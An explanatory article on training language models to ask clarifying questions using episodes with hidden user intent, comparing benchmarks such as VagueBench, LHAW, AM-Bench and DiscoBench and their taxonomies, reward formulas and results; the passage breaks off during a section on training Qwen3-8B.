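# Training Language Models to Ask Questions with Tasks That Hide What the User Wants

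## What a hidden-intent training episode is

Hidden-intent training is a way of teaching language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, to ask a clarifying question when a request leaves out something they need. The model practises on tasks where the training system has a full record of what the user wants and the model has only part of it. The model can get the missing part by asking a sensible question. If it guesses instead, it will often be wrong, and the training system can detect the error using the full record.

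A *language model* takes in text and produces more text, one short fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers first set these by training the model to predict the next fragment across an enormous body of writing. After this stage, the model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers turn it into a good one by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as requests paired with good replies. This adjusts the parameters to make similar replies more likely.

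In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes several attempts at the same request, and a checking procedure gives each attempt a number called the *reward*. The training system then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. Nobody has to write an ideal reply for the model to copy, but the check must give better attempts higher rewards, because the model will learn to produce whatever scores well.

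The model also needs someone to answer its questions. Real people are too slow and expensive for the thousands of conversations that training takes, so developers usually use a *simulated user*, a program (most often another language model) that plays the person making the request.

### The parts of an episode

An *episode* is one training exchange, from the user's first request to the model's final answer or action. The training system holds the *full specification*, a complete statement of what the user wants, but the model receives only an incomplete message, the *visible request*. Each item in the full specification that is missing from the visible request is a *hidden detail*, and the hidden details together are the *hidden intent*.

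The model can then ask or answer. If it asks, the simulated user replies under a *disclosure rule*, which sets the hidden details it may reveal in response to each question. Once the model commits to a final output or runs out of turns, a check scores that output against the full specification, and the score contributes to the reward. The check can be a program that compares two numbers for a maths problem, but for a piece of writing it is usually another language model that looks for each thing the user wanted. Some episodes, called *complete episodes*, have nothing missing from the visible request, so the model should answer without asking.

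*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A user wants a summary of an article (the job) in five bullet points (the format) that concentrate on its economic implications (the focus). These three items are the full specification. The model sees only "Help me work on this article", so all three are hidden details. As far as the model can tell, the user might equally want a translation or an edit.

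The simulated user reveals a hidden detail only when the model asks a question that matches it in meaning, and answers irrelevant questions with a noncommittal reply such as "you decide for me". If one question matches two hidden details, the user reveals both. For example, a model that asks what the user wants done with the article learns that the task is a summary. If it then asks what form the summary should take and whether it should focus on any particular aspect, it learns in one reply that the user wants bullet points and an economic focus. A model that asks who wrote the article uses up a turn and gets only "I'm not sure about that".

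Zhang and colleagues score the final answer with F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Precision (P) is the share of the wishes reflected in the answer that the user really had, so it falls when the model adds requirements the user didn't have. Recall (R) is the share of the user's wishes that the answer meets, so it falls when the model leaves something out. To score a whole conversation, they subtract a small penalty for each question. The table shows the scores for three possible attempts, with an illustrative penalty of 0.05 per question.

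| What the model does | What it learns | Final answer | Wishes met | F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the job, then about format and focus | All three hidden details | Five bullet points on the economic implications | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Answers at once | Nothing | General summary in three paragraphs | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Asks who wrote the article, then answers | Nothing | General summary in three paragraphs | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

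The average reward is about 0.50, so training on these attempts would make the well-aimed questions more likely and the pointless question and the plain guess less likely. The pointless question scores below the guess, as it should, because asking is rewarded only when it brings in information that improves the answer. A single question covering job, format and focus would score 0.95, so training would also encourage the model to bundle its questions, whether or not a real person would like answering them all at once. In their actual training, Zhang and colleagues go further and reward each question separately, for the hidden details it brings out and for the quality of the final answers that tend to follow it.

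### Why ordinary training gives little practice in asking

Most requests in ordinary training include everything the model needs to answer them. For example, if a maths problem gives all its numbers, asking the user a question can't improve the answer. A model that asks a question instead of answering scores zero, because the check requires a number.

When a request in the training set happens to lack a detail, a question still scores zero, because ordinary training usually ends after a single reply and nobody answers the question. A guess that is right one time in ten earns 0.1 on average, so reinforcement learning will favour even a bad guess over a question. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, which asked a question on fewer than 11% of requests with missing information, and they blame this sort of training. They infer this from how the models behave, since the makers of commercial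 models do not publish their training data, but the reward calculation supports their inference.

### What happens when instructions arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) sets out to measure how much the habit of answering early hurts a model's performance. The researchers took 600 complete instructions from existing test sets and split each one into pieces called shards. A language model proposed the split, reworded each piece as something a person might type and checked that no information was missing. The researchers then reviewed the results by hand, which took about three hours per hundred instructions.

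One of the maths problems is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" In four later messages, the user adds that Jay is playing against his sister, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt. Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that calculates the answer before the user mentions the melting will get three hours.

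The simulated user, a small model (GPT-4o-mini), had the whole instruction and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation. The tested model was not told that the request was incomplete. A checker scored each answer the model gave, and the conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out. Only the best answer counted, so the model got several tries in the split condition but one in the ordinary condition. Laban and colleagues read several hundred of the conversations and found errors by the simulated user or the checker in under 5% of them, and errors that hurt the tested model in under 2%.

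They ran 15 models this way, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to the strongest systems of early 2025, on six kinds of task, with ten runs for each combination of model, instruction and condition. That came to more than 200,000 conversations. For comparison, each model also received the complete instruction in one message, and the pieces as a bulleted list in one message. The scores for GPT-4.1, out of 100, are typical:

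| Task | What the model must produce | Complete instruction | Pieces in one list | Pieces one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database | A database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Actions | Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths | A number | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summary | A summary of some twenty documents, with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

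Every model did worse on every task when the pieces came one at a time, except Cohere's Command-A, which scored about the same on table captions (27.7 against 27.9). On average, models lost 39% of their score on the complete instruction. Rewording the problems doesn't explain the loss, because models kept 95.1% of their performance in the list condition, which used the same rewording. Strong models lost about as large a share as weak ones. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) similarly reports that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept around 60% of their single-message performance.

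Most of the loss came from inconsistency on tasks the models could still do. Laban and colleagues compared a model's good runs on an instruction (the 90th percentile of its ten scores) with its bad ones (the 10th percentile). When the instruction came in pieces, the good runs scored only 16% lower, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points.

When the researchers looked for causes, they found that models proposed full solutions too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept building on their own wrong answers after the missing information arrived. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports this explanation. It reproduces the drop in performance on maths problems and finds that performance partly recovers when the model's earlier replies are deleted from the conversation.

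Simple fixes did little. When the simulated user repeated all the earlier pieces in every message, GPT-4o's average over four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 for the complete instruction. Reducing the randomness in the model's output helped with complete instructions but hardly at all with split ones. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) add in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, the conference version of the paper, that warning the model that the conversation would be incomplete gained about one percentage point. In a follow-up with 31 of the more complex instructions, splitting the instruction into just two pieces was enough to make GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's scores fall sharply.

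Scores did not drop on one task, in which Laban and colleagues had models translate a German document that arrived two sentences at a time. New sentences leave the translation of earlier ones mostly intact, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer. Late information does harm when it overturns what the model has already concluded.

The experiment has an important limit as a guide to teaching models to ask questions. Its simulated user reveals another piece of information after each reply, whether or not the model asked for it. A model that only waited would have done as well as one that asked good questions, so the 39% measures the harm from answering too soon, not the benefit of asking well. Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse than these simulated ones, because real people misunderstand, give up, or never supply the last piece. That is plausible,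 but they did not test it.

### Retests on later models

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team reran the six tasks on newer models and the accuracy loss shrank from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on Python code. The source was a post on X, so few details are available for checking the figure.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested nine recent models in a harder setting, where the simulated user also changes its mind about details and switches between related tasks. GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on maths problems, and all nine models lost between 16% and 23% of their maths score. Software repair results varied widely: DeepSeek V3.2's score did not drop, while GPT 5.1's fell to zero after it used up its allowed tool calls. Because the simulated users change their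 requests as well as revealing them, these figures can't be compared directly with the original 39%.

A separate study, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026), used the splitting method on 750 questions that each require several linked facts. Across ten models, the average score fell by 17% when the models worked from memory and by 11.7% when they could search documents. For some of the search methods, much of the loss came from the rewording, so the clean result of the original list condition doesn't hold everywhere.

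The effect has persisted in newer models and when other researchers tested it, though it was smaller in most of these tests. Training can shrink it further. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%, partly by teaching it not to answer while information was still missing.

### Two ways of building episodes

Laban and colleagues built a test from complete tasks with known answers, and such tasks can be used for training too. A builder can *remove details from a complete task*, keep the original as the full specification, and have the simulated user supply the details when the model asks for them, as in the article example. The other method is to *give a simulated user private goals*, preferences or constraints. For example, the simulated user might be a traveller who has a fixed budget and hates early flights,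 and who opens by asking for a flight to Lisbon.

Either way, the builder has the missing information written down before the episode begins, so the training system can check whether a question brought out a hidden detail and whether the final answer is consistent with it. Records of real conversations seldom allow these checks. If someone types "Help me work on this article", gets a general summary and leaves, the log doesn't show whether they wanted that.

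## Kinds of missing information

A task builder has to choose what information to hide from the model. The choice matters because different kinds of missing information call for different responses, and models detect some kinds much more readily than others.

### Four situations that look alike

An *ambiguous request* has two or more readings, each leading to a different acceptable answer. "Who won Wimbledon last year?" could be about the men's or the women's tournament. A model can often answer both readings instead of asking which one the user meant.

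An *underspecified request* lacks information the model needs to do the task the way the user wants. "Book me a flight" leaves out the destination and date, and there are too many possibilities to cover in a short list, so the model has to ask.

A request with a *false premise* contains a mistake, such as asking for a summary of chapter 12 of a ten-chapter book. The model should point out the mistake and may also need to ask which chapter the user meant. If it summarises chapter 10 without saying so, the user may never find out.

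Sometimes the missing part was *stated earlier in the conversation*. If a user mentions a budget of €900 and four messages later writes "recommend a laptop", the model already has the budget and shouldn't ask for it again. Zhang and colleagues discarded messages that depend on earlier ones when they filtered over 100,000 real requests to make VagueBench, the dataset behind the article example. However, their simulated user dismisses repeated questions, which gives a model some reason to keep track of what it has already learned.

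These distinctions are harder to apply to realistic requests. "List the top customers" is ambiguous because "top" could reasonably mean highest revenue or most orders. It is also underspecified because it doesn't specify the number of customers or the period. A model could show both revenue and order counts and still use the wrong period.

"Use the latest dataset" can fall into any of the four groups. If a folder holds one file uploaded yesterday with January's figures and another uploaded last week with March's, "latest" could mean either one. If the model doesn't know where the datasets are, the request is underspecified. If the folder is empty, the request has a false premise, and if the user named the file two messages ago, nothing is missing. Often the model can find out what it needs by opening the folder. A builder therefore has to know what the model can see and look up, because the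 wording alone isn't enough to identify the kind of gap.

### The classifications builders use

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, sort missing information by the part it plays in a task. Their tasks are for *agents*, models that carry out work in many steps using software tools. They have four classes:

- *Goal*: what to produce, and what counts as finished. "Write the summary" leaves open who it is for and how long it should be.
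- *Constraint*: the thresholds, limits and methods to apply. They put "List top customers" here.
- *Input*: which data, file or system to use. "Use the latest dataset" belongs here.
- *Context*: background knowledge, such as which team "the team" is in "Send the report to the team".

They got these classes by looking for recurring kinds of missing information in agents' failures on 33 office tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company. This is better than guessing, but only 7 of the 33 tasks had at least one fully successful run in three attempts, so some of the failures may have had little to do with missing information.

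Their later results also raise doubts about the context class. Five models were tested on 100 incomplete tasks built from MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use. A task counted as solved if one of three attempts worked. The models solved between 31% and 49% of the tasks that lacked a goal, constraint or input detail, but 75% to 92% of those that lacked a context detail. The context scores are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests there were only about a dozen such tasks. The office set, which comes from the same source as the classes, had no context tasks left after filtering. Missing context may be easy to guess, or it may be hard to remove from tasks like these.

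For VagueBench, Zhang and colleagues instead draw on argument-structure theory, which is about how a verb determines what else a sentence needs, and speech-act theory, which is about what people do by speaking, such as ordering or promising. They look for four kinds of cue, grouped into two layers. The *intent layer* covers what the user wants done, and its cues are the action verb ("summarize") and the phrase that makes the sentence a request ("Help me"). The *detail layer* covers how to do it, and its cues are the form of the output ("five bullet points") and its scope ("focusing on the economic implications"). The average complete request in the dataset has 1.36 intents and 4.63 details.

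*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) makes six variants of every task by either blurring or removing one of three types of information (goal, context or constraint). Blurring leaves several reasonable interpretations and corresponds roughly to an ambiguous request, while removal corresponds roughly to an underspecified one.

Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, built DiscoBench for agents that answer hard factual questions by searching the web. It has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 gaps of four types:

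- *Entity* (176 gaps): several people, works or places fit the description.
- *Factual inaccuracy* (125): the question contains an error, which makes it a false-premise request.
- *Version* (109): the answer depends on the date or edition.
- *Criteria* (53): the answer depends on the standard used for ranking or judging.

"Top customers" would be a criteria gap here and "latest dataset" a version gap. CLAMBER, a 2024 benchmark by Tong Zhang, Peixin Qin and colleagues, tests whether models can identify ambiguous requests and write questions about them. Zhang and colleagues group CLAMBER with work on requests that have several valid readings, rather than requests where the user left something out.

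### Turning a class into a training task

To generate tasks from a classification of missing information, the builder picks a class, finds the words in a complete request that give that kind of information, deletes them or makes them vaguer, and records the original information as hidden details.

The table shows the VagueBench and LHAW labels for the article request, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications". Zhang and colleagues assigned the VagueBench labels themselves. The LHAW labels come from applying Pu and colleagues' definitions to the same sentence.

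| Words removed or blurred | VagueBench | LHAW | What the model might receive | Hidden detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "summarize" | Intent layer, action verb | Goal | "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" | The job is a summary |
| "into five bullet points" | Detail layer, output form | Goal | "Help me summarize this article, focusing on the economic implications" | The format |
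| "focusing on the economic implications" | Detail layer, scope | Goal | "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points" | The focus |
| "this article" | Kept as the topic | Input | "Help me summarize into five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" | Which article |

The two classifications would produce different training data from this sentence. LHAW's goal class includes the job, the format and the focus, which VagueBench separates, so a builder who samples evenly across LHAW's classes would treat them as one kind of missing information. LHAW can also hide which article the user means, whereas VagueBench always keeps the topic.

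VagueBench also removes its layers in a fixed order. Its *intent-vague* requests lack only the intent cues, as in the first row of the table, and its *fully vague* requests lack details as well, leaving "Help me work on this article". It therefore never produces the requests in the second and third rows, where the job is clear but a detail is missing. This omission is strange, because Zhang and colleagues themselves give "recommend a laptop" with no budget as an example of a gap. A model trained on VagueBench practises asking about a missing detail only partway through a conversation, after it has found out what the job is.

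The records need checking, because a careless rewrite can leave in the request a detail that was meant to be hidden. Zhang and colleagues compare what remains in each vague request with the full list of intents and details, and regenerate the request if the difference doesn't match the record. For agents, the tools can also reveal hidden information, so Huang and colleagues compare the tool names, descriptions, replies and error messages with those of the complete task. For example, if the request omits the output format but an error message includes it, the agent can learn the format by making a mistake.

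To make a request ambiguous, Tao and colleagues look for a step in the question where similar alternatives exist, and replace the distinguishing feature with one that several candidates share. For instance, a question that identifies a film by its director and year could keep only the director. They use a step only if the rest of the question still makes sense after the edit and a single clue from the user would identify the right candidate.

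### Which gaps lead agents to ask

AM-Bench allows the most direct comparison because it applies every kind of gap to the same tasks. Huang and colleagues adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, including counting the lines in a file, setting directory permissions and scheduling a meeting. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted six variants of each task, and the researchers reviewed them. In the line-counting task, the complete request is for the number of lines. The blurred-goal request is for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the removed-goal request contains only the file's location and some rules about what not to use.

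They ran five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3) in each of four *harnesses*, the software that feeds a model its information and carries out its tool calls. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A program checked whether the agent finished the intended task and followed the task's rules, and a run succeeded only if the agent did both. When requests were complete, 76.5% of runs succeeded.

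Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so a run that stopped to ask usually counts as a failure. To estimate the effect of answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete request. The last column shows the resulting success rate. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Gap | Asked | Finished | Kept to the rules | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
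|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal blurred | 13.2 | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal removed | 31.8 | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context blurred | 11.7 | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context removed | 15.6 | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraint blurred | 5.8 | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraint removed | 4.9 | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Agents asked questions most often when the goal was missing entirely, but still in under a third of runs. Agents also left tasks unfinished without asking. In one analysis of GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness with the goal removed, 112 of 141 runs followed the rules but didn't finish the task, and only 55 of those 112 contained a question.

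Agents asked fewer questions when a goal or a piece of context was blurred than when it was removed, probably because a blurred request still gives them something to do. Pu and colleagues similarly noticed that phrases like "the file" led agents to confident wrong assumptions, where a deletion might have made them ask. Removing the goal is estimated to do less harm than blurring it, because agents ask in many more of the affected runs. The estimates are optimistic, since they assume that the answer restores everything missing and that the agent then does as well as it would have with the complete request.

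When context was unclear, agents tended to search. Runs with blurred context used an average of 181,000 tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), compared with 107,000 for runs with complete requests, but their success rate was still almost 49 percentage points lower.

Missing constraints led to the fewest questions. Agents finished these tasks about as often as complete ones, but broke rules that the request hadn't mentioned. The zero in the last row is partly due to the task design. In the scheduling task, the complete request forbids opening private profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions include warnings that these expose protected material. The removed-constraint version drops the rule and the warnings, and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that does so fails, but a sensible person probably would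 too, so the result is weak evidence that agents handle constraints carelessly. Episodes built this way would also be poor training, since the model could only do well by asking permission for almost everything. The blurred version is a fairer test because it still prohibits secret material, and agents asked in only 5.8% of those runs.

The harness had a large effect on how often agents asked. Averaged over the six variants, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. But with every model and in every harness, agents asked more often when the goal was removed than when it was blurred.

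In DiscoBench, Tao and colleagues similarly found that models tend to detect factual inaccuracies more easily than the other types, probably because a search turns up evidence that contradicts the question. Entity and criteria gaps are harder to detect because each candidate fits the description and nothing the agent finds looks wrong. The best of eleven models answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. Removing the gaps raised the accuracy of the five retested models by 27 to 40 percentage points.

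In DiscoBench, agents that searched and then asked the user got past a gap 93.4% of the time, against 56.5% for those that guessed with little searching and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly and then guessed. The agents chose when to ask, so these groups may not have faced equally hard gaps, and the simulated user's clue was written to resolve the gap. The difference is still large, and it compounds when a question has several gaps. A question can have up to three, and if each guess succeeds 56.5% of the time independently of the others, an agent that guesses at all three gets past all of them only 18% of the time.

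Telling models in advance to watch for ambiguity raised their score for detecting it from 45.3 to 64.9, on a scale that penalises both missed gaps and needless questions. Accuracy on the full questions rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%, since models need other skills to get from noticing a gap to the right answer.

On the ordinary chat requests in VagueBench, models rarely asked questions, and removing more information didn't reliably make them ask more. Removing details as well as the job raised GPT-5.4's rate of asking from 1.6% to 10.8%, but left Claude Sonnet 4.6's about the same (8.8% and 8.4%).

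### How far the classifications agree

The classifications sometimes use the same term for different things. A "constraint" in LHAW is a threshold, filter or method, such as the definition of a top customer. In AM-Bench it is a permission or prohibition, such as which records the agent may open. "Context" in AM-Bench includes the files and data sources that LHAW classes as input. This explains why missing context barely hurt agents in LHAW but cut success from 76.5% to 19.4% in AM-Bench. Much of what AM-Bench removed as context would count as input in LHAW, where removing input seriously hurt agents' performance.

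LHAW and AM-Bench both have a goal class, which separates what to produce from the information needed to produce it. VagueBench's intent layer covers part of the same ground. DiscoBench needs no goal class because the task is always to answer a factual question, and it is the only one of the four with a class for false premises. None of the four has a class for information stated earlier in the conversation, so a builder who wants a model to check there before asking has to create those cases separately.

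The agreement between LHAW and AM-Bench is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Huang and colleagues drew on LHAW when they designed AM-Bench's classes. They also drew on requirements engineering, the part of software development that establishes what a system should do. Only LHAW's classes came directly from observed failures. VagueBench's came from linguistic theory. Tao and colleagues describe their four types as representative of objective question answering, and seem to have chosen them by informed judgement.

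Zhang and colleagues checked their labels against human annotators and found strong agreement (a kappa of at least 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This shows that people and models can apply the labels consistently, but not that the labels separate gaps that models handle differently. AM-Bench's results suggest that a useful classification should do so. Agents asked about goals at clearly different rates depending on whether the information was vague or missing, but neither VagueBench's layers nor LHAW's four classes record this distinction.

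## Withholding details from a complete task

The simplest way to build an incomplete task is to remove one argument of a tool call, which is a value the tool needs before it can run. A weather service needs a location, so deleting "in Pittsburgh" from "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" makes the request incomplete. Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) produced 599 incomplete requests this way in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*. GPT-4o wrote 575 complete requests for a collection of 906 working tools, and the researchers checked the requests and deleted arguments by hand. There are more incomplete requests than complete ones because a request with two arguments can produce two incomplete versions.

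Tasks that use tools take much less work to build because the tool's definition already lists the details that can be withheld. It is also clear that a missing location matters, because the weather service can't run without one. Withholding details roughly halved the pass rates, from 67% to 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 36% for GPT-4o.

Some of the remaining passes look suspicious, because on 33% of the incomplete requests GPT-4o claimed to have all the information it needed and then passed. The missing value may have been easy to guess, or the grader, also GPT-4o, may have accepted a plausible answer built on the wrong value. The grader judged whether the response solved the request and did not compare the model's argument with the deleted one. Keeping the deleted value and checking the model's argument against it avoids this grading problem.

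Most requests don't come with a list of arguments, so the builder has to make one.

### From a complete text to an episode

The general procedure has six steps:

1. Pick a complete task.
2. Split it into atomic details, each stating one fact.
3. Weight the details by how much they matter.
4. Choose which ones to hide.
5. Rewrite the rest as something a person might type.
6. Keep the hidden details as the answer key, which the simulated user answers from and the check scores against.

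LHAW and VagueBench follow this outline, with some steps missing or merged. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) does the same to train a model to ask questions before it writes the instructions for an image generator.

| Step | LHAW | VagueBench | Learning to Clarify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete task | Agent tasks that strong models can at least partly do | Real requests to a commercial assistant | Long descriptions of photographs |
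| Details | Spans copied from the request | Intents, and details as name–value pairs | One-fact sentences |
| Weights | Criticality and guessability | None | Importance, from 0 to 1 |
| What to hide | Filtered by a priority score | Intent cues first, then details | Random draw that favours important details |
| Rewriting | Edits the chosen span, keeps the rest | Short fluency rewrite | New request of one to three sentences |
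| Answer key | Removed text and expected questions | Trigger words and ready-made replies | A yes/no question for each detail |

### Picking and splitting

Zhang and colleagues first filtered about 100,000 real requests down to 4,930. Rules about length and unsafe content removed 48.7%, and a language model then removed 39.3% as greetings, test strings or messages that depend on earlier ones. Another 6.1% were dropped because they had too little detail to be worth removing any of it.

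M R and colleagues started with 2,000 descriptions from DOCCI, a collection of photographs that human annotators described at length. They wanted to hide up to 15 details in each description and leave at least five, so they dropped those that yielded fewer than 20, which left 479.

All three teams use language models to do the splitting. Zhang and colleagues have two copies of one model label each request independently, and a different model settles disagreements. M R and colleagues ask Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, for self-contained sentences, each with a weight and a yes-or-no question for a judge. The details for one photograph of a road sign include "The caution sign features a black horse and buggy" (weight 0.9) and "A tree is present in the scene" (0.5).

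Pu and colleagues have the model copy the exact words that carry the information, rather than paraphrase them, so that the next step can cut those words. They can also show the model a successful run of the task and the list of checkpoints that the graders use, and have it record which checkpoints depend on each span. This is better than asking a model what seems important without that evidence, but it only works for tasks that already have a grader.

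### Choosing what to hide

LHAW's extraction model gives every span two scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1. *Criticality* is what happens if the agent uses the wrong value: 1 if the task fails, 0.5 if the result is merely worse, 0 if the difference is cosmetic. *Guessability* is whether the agent could recover the right value after the span is gone. The two combine into one number:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

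The name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the wrong name fails the task and nobody can guess the right one. An input file scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 if the agent might find it by listing the folder. A value that everyone uses by default scores 0 however critical it is, since the agent will get it right anyway.

The formula is crude, with only four possible results (0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1), and both inputs are one model's judgments. Pu and colleagues therefore run agents on each incomplete task to check whether the missing span matters. Unlike a plain importance score, though, the formula reflects that the best detail to hide is one the model needs and can't infer.

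M R and colleagues choose which details to hide at random, without replacement, with probability proportional to weight, and don't score how guessable each detail is. A detail weighted 0.9 is 1.8 times as likely to be picked first as one weighted 0.5. They also vary the number of hidden details between 1 and 15, so that the model can't rely on asking a fixed number of questions. The training set therefore includes *guessable details*, which the model can infer without asking. In the road-sign picture, a blue sky has a weight of 0.7 and can be hidden, even though the request says that it's daytime. LHAW's formula would probably exclude it.

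Hiding a few guessable details can be reasonable, since people often leave out the obvious and a model should learn not to ask about it. But it makes the scores harder to interpret, because the model gets some credit without asking anything.

Zhang and colleagues always remove intent cues first and then details, without weighting them. On average, a request still expresses 77.0% of its original information after the first stage and 18.7% after the second. This method is easy to reproduce, but it is as likely to remove a detail that hardly matters as one that decides the answer.

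### Rewriting without leaving clues

LHAW can obscure a span in three ways. *Delete* removes it, *vaguify* replaces it with a vague expression, and *genericize* replaces it with a generic phrase. Pu and colleagues show all three on a spreadsheet task, where they obscure the colour code in an instruction to turn the header cells sky blue and the words "horizontally centered" in an instruction about the cell values.

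| Strategy | Header cells | Cell values |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "to skyblue (#87CEEB)" | "horizontally centered in their cells" |
| Delete | No colour mentioned | "in their cells" |
| Vaguify | "to a specific shade of blue" | "centered in their cells" |
| Genericize | "to an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned in their cells" |

Deletion turns the second instruction into "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which no one would write. A model could learn to ask whenever it sees a sentence that odd, which wouldn't help it with real users. Vaguifying hides the shade of blue but reveals that the user wants a specific one, and it barely hides the alignment. Genericizing produces the most natural wording, although "appropriate" and "suitably" arguably leave the decision to the agent. The published benchmark uses only deletion and removes one or two spans per task.

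Another of their examples shows a different kind of leak. The complete task tells an agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, and to create a payroll file with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The incomplete version drops the instruction to calculate anything, and the agent is expected to ask what calculation to perform. But the "Total Earnings" heading and the word "payroll" in the file name remain, so an agent can work out the answer without asking.

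M R and colleagues try to prevent this by having the model write a new request. The model sees the full description and the list of details to remove, and is told not to "state, entail, or hint at" any of them. If another part of the description depends on a removed detail, the model has to rephrase that part too. The new road-sign request is three sentences long, with 14 details included and 8 omitted. This reads more naturally than a sentence with a detail cut out. But a model rewriting everything may drop a detail it was supposed to keep or let a hidden one through, and M R and colleagues, unlike Zhang and colleagues, describe no separate check for this.

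### The answer key

The information a builder stores with a task depends on who will use it, which in VagueBench is mostly the simulated user. In one episode, the visible request is "Palo Alto Japanese food", but the user wants a restaurant near University Avenue for a business dinner, with a private room and at about $120 a head. The record for the budget lists the topics that should trigger it (budget, price, spending) and the reply the simulated user should give, so a model that asks "roughly how much do you want to spend?" is told the budget.

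M R and colleagues give their simulated user the whole description. To keep it from saying too much, they instruct it to answer only what the model asked, reveal one thing at a time, and respond to open-ended questions with "Ask me about one specific thing." Their answer key, the list of yes/no questions, is for the judge, which reads the model's final description without the conversation, so a detail counts only if the model wrote it there.

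### Scoring a dialogue

The score is *recovered utility*, the weighted share of the hidden details that turn up in the final description:

u_rec(y) = Σ wᵢ χᵢ(y) / Σ wᵢ, with both sums over the hidden details

Here y is the final description, wᵢ is the weight of hidden detail i, and χᵢ(y) is 1 if the judge finds that detail in the description and 0 otherwise. The result runs from 0, when the model recovered no hidden details, to 1. Details that were already in the request don't count, because the model has them from the start and has instructions to preserve them.

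A cut-down version of the road-sign picture shows how this works. Suppose the full specification says that a yellow caution sign stands on a tall pole in daytime, and adds four details with the weights from the real example:

- the sign shows a black horse and buggy (0.9)
- the background is a blue sky (0.7)
- the sign is weathered (0.6)
- there is a tree in the scene (0.5)

The builder hides all four, and the visible request becomes "A yellow caution sign on a tall pole, photographed in the daytime". The hidden weights add up to 2.7. Suppose also that the user will answer two questions before expecting the picture. When the model writes its description, it is told to fill any remaining gap with the most likely choice, so it picks a blue sky for an outdoor photograph in daytime.

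| What the model does | Hidden details in the description | Weighted score | Unweighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what is on the sign, then whether it looks new or worn | Horse and buggy, weathered, blue sky (guessed) | 2.2 / 2.7 = 0.81 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Asks what colour the sky is, then whether there are any trees | Blue sky, tree | 1.2 / 2.7 = 0.44 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Asks nothing | Blue sky (guessed) | 0.7 / 2.7 = 0.26 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

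Both dialogues use two questions, but the second uses one to ask about the sky, which the model would have got right without asking. Measuring how much a dialogue helped requires comparing it with the bottom row.

M R and colleagues train on the unweighted score. They report that the choice makes no practical difference, because the two scores correlate at 0.985 or above and rank all their test conditions in the same order. This is believable because the random draw already favours heavy details, so the hidden ones tend to have similar weights. But the choice fits poorly with their opening example, a picture of a family at breakfast, where the wood of the table matters more than the food if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. A reward that counts every hidden detail equally can't teach a model to ask about the table first.

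### Training Qwen3-8B

They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. They used 290 of the 479 descriptions for training, 111 for choosing the best version of the model and 78 for the final test. At each training step the model attempted eight tasks 32 times each. In every attempt it had to ask exactly as many questions as there were hidden details, and a simulated user answered all of them.

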